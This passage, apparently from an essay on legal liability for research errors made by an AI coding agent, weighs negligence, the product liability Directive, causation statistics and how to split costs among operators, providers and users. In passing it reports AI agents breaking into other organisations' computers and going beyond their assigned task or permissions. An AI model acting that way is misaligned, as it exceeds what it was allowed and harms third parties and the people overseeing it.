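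In the second, a university runs the API for anyone to use. Its users pay nothing and have probably accepted terms that exclude liability. They might succeed in a negligence claim if the university had supplied the figure to a particular group for a particular purpose, because that is closer to *Hedley Byrne* than to *Caparo*. An email from the survey team confirming that 10.4% was suitable for planning clinics could therefore matter more in court than the code.

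The university might not be exempt from the Directive, because free supply can still be commercial and the Directive's introduction includes products made for publicly funded services. It would have a good argument that the exemption applied if it had released the software as open source, but a much weaker one if it had kept the code private, even though the API would return the same wrong number in both cases.

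The third version has a customer and a contract, but the contract may cover little of the loss. If a research group pays €200 a month and the contract limits damages to six months' fees, the group can recover €1,200 of its €9,000 loss. The health authority has no contract with the API's supplier. It might have one with the research group that advised it, and could argue that a careful adviser would have noticed the sudden fall from 12.0%. If the authority won, the group would owe €160,000, even though it neither wrote the code nor ran the service, and could recover no more than €1,200 from the supplier.

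The Directive covers personal injury, so a patient's harm is the right kind of damage. But the court would first have to accept that the API itself, not just the information it returned, caused the injury. The patient would also have to trace the effect of the dropped records through the group's advice, the authority's budget and the missing places to the delay in their own treatment.

The last step, proving that the error delayed a particular patient, is difficult even with good statistics. The 32 missing places delayed treatment for 3,200 people. If 2,000 others would have waited too long anyway, 5,200 people waited too long in total, and the chance that the error delayed any one of them is 62%. If 4,800 others would have waited too long anyway, the total is 8,000 and the chance is 40%. An English court normally asks whether something is more likely than not, so the patient might succeed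 in the first case and fail in the second, although the institute made the same error in both. Some courts would not accept such figures as proof about an individual.

The law therefore does not usually compensate people for a wrong research figure, or for the false conclusion, wasted month or misdirected budget that follows from it. The wrong figure can still be a breach of contract, and it can lead to an injury for which someone can claim.

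If the groups sued the company that supplied the agent, they would face the same obstacles as before, because their losses are purely economic. A patient could argue that the agent was a defective product, and the supplier could not reduce its liability by blaming Moreau's careless approval. But the supplier could reply that an agent that sometimes writes a bad cleaning rule is as safe as the public expects, since everyone knows that programmers make mistakes and that institutes should test their code. That reply would probably succeed today, but it may become weaker as providers advertise agents that can work without supervision.

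### Who should pay

There is a good case for making the operator pay. The institute chose the task, gave the agent its permissions, and could have asked the survey team which people lacked a postcode. It can also buy insurance. Having to pay for errors would give it a reason to spend an afternoon writing the record-count test.

The strongest objection is that the parties have unequal bargaining power. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises the freedom of large AI developers to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent the harm. A small laboratory can't retrain a model that takes reckless shortcuts or negotiate the terms of its subscription.

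That is a reason to make providers pay for some failures. Van Sparrentak compares AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison works well for the agents that broke into other organisations' computers, since the victims had no say in how the agents were trained or tested. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The comparison works less well for the survey, because a charger should never explode, but whether to drop an incomplete record depends on the study, and the provider can't know the right answer for each one. If providers had to pay for every such mistake, they might raise their prices or refuse to let agents work on health data.

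Downstream users are a third possibility. Only they know what they are using the figure for, and therefore how much damage an error could do. A health authority about to spend €4.8 million on 240 clinic places can afford to have somebody check the figure it is relying on, while a student who cites the same figure in an essay can't and doesn't need to. But it would be unfair to expect users to find an error in records they never saw.

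The fairest way to divide liability is by what each party could have prevented. Operators should pay when an agent does its assigned job badly, because they know the job and can test the result. Providers should pay when an agent goes beyond its task or permissions and harms someone else, and their terms of service should not be able to shift that cost to a small customer. Users should bear part of the loss if they ignored a warning or made an expensive decision without running a check available to them. Volunteers should pay nothing for honest mistakes, since most could not afford to and many would stop publishing their code if they were liable.

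Lawsuits would still be a poor remedy for most research errors. The three groups lost €27,000 in total, and lawyers and expert witnesses for a case about an AI agent's actions could easily cost more. A research funder could instead require any service it pays for to keep a small reserve to pay for correcting its users' work. The groups would get their money without having to prove fault, and the institute would lose less by admitting the error quickly.
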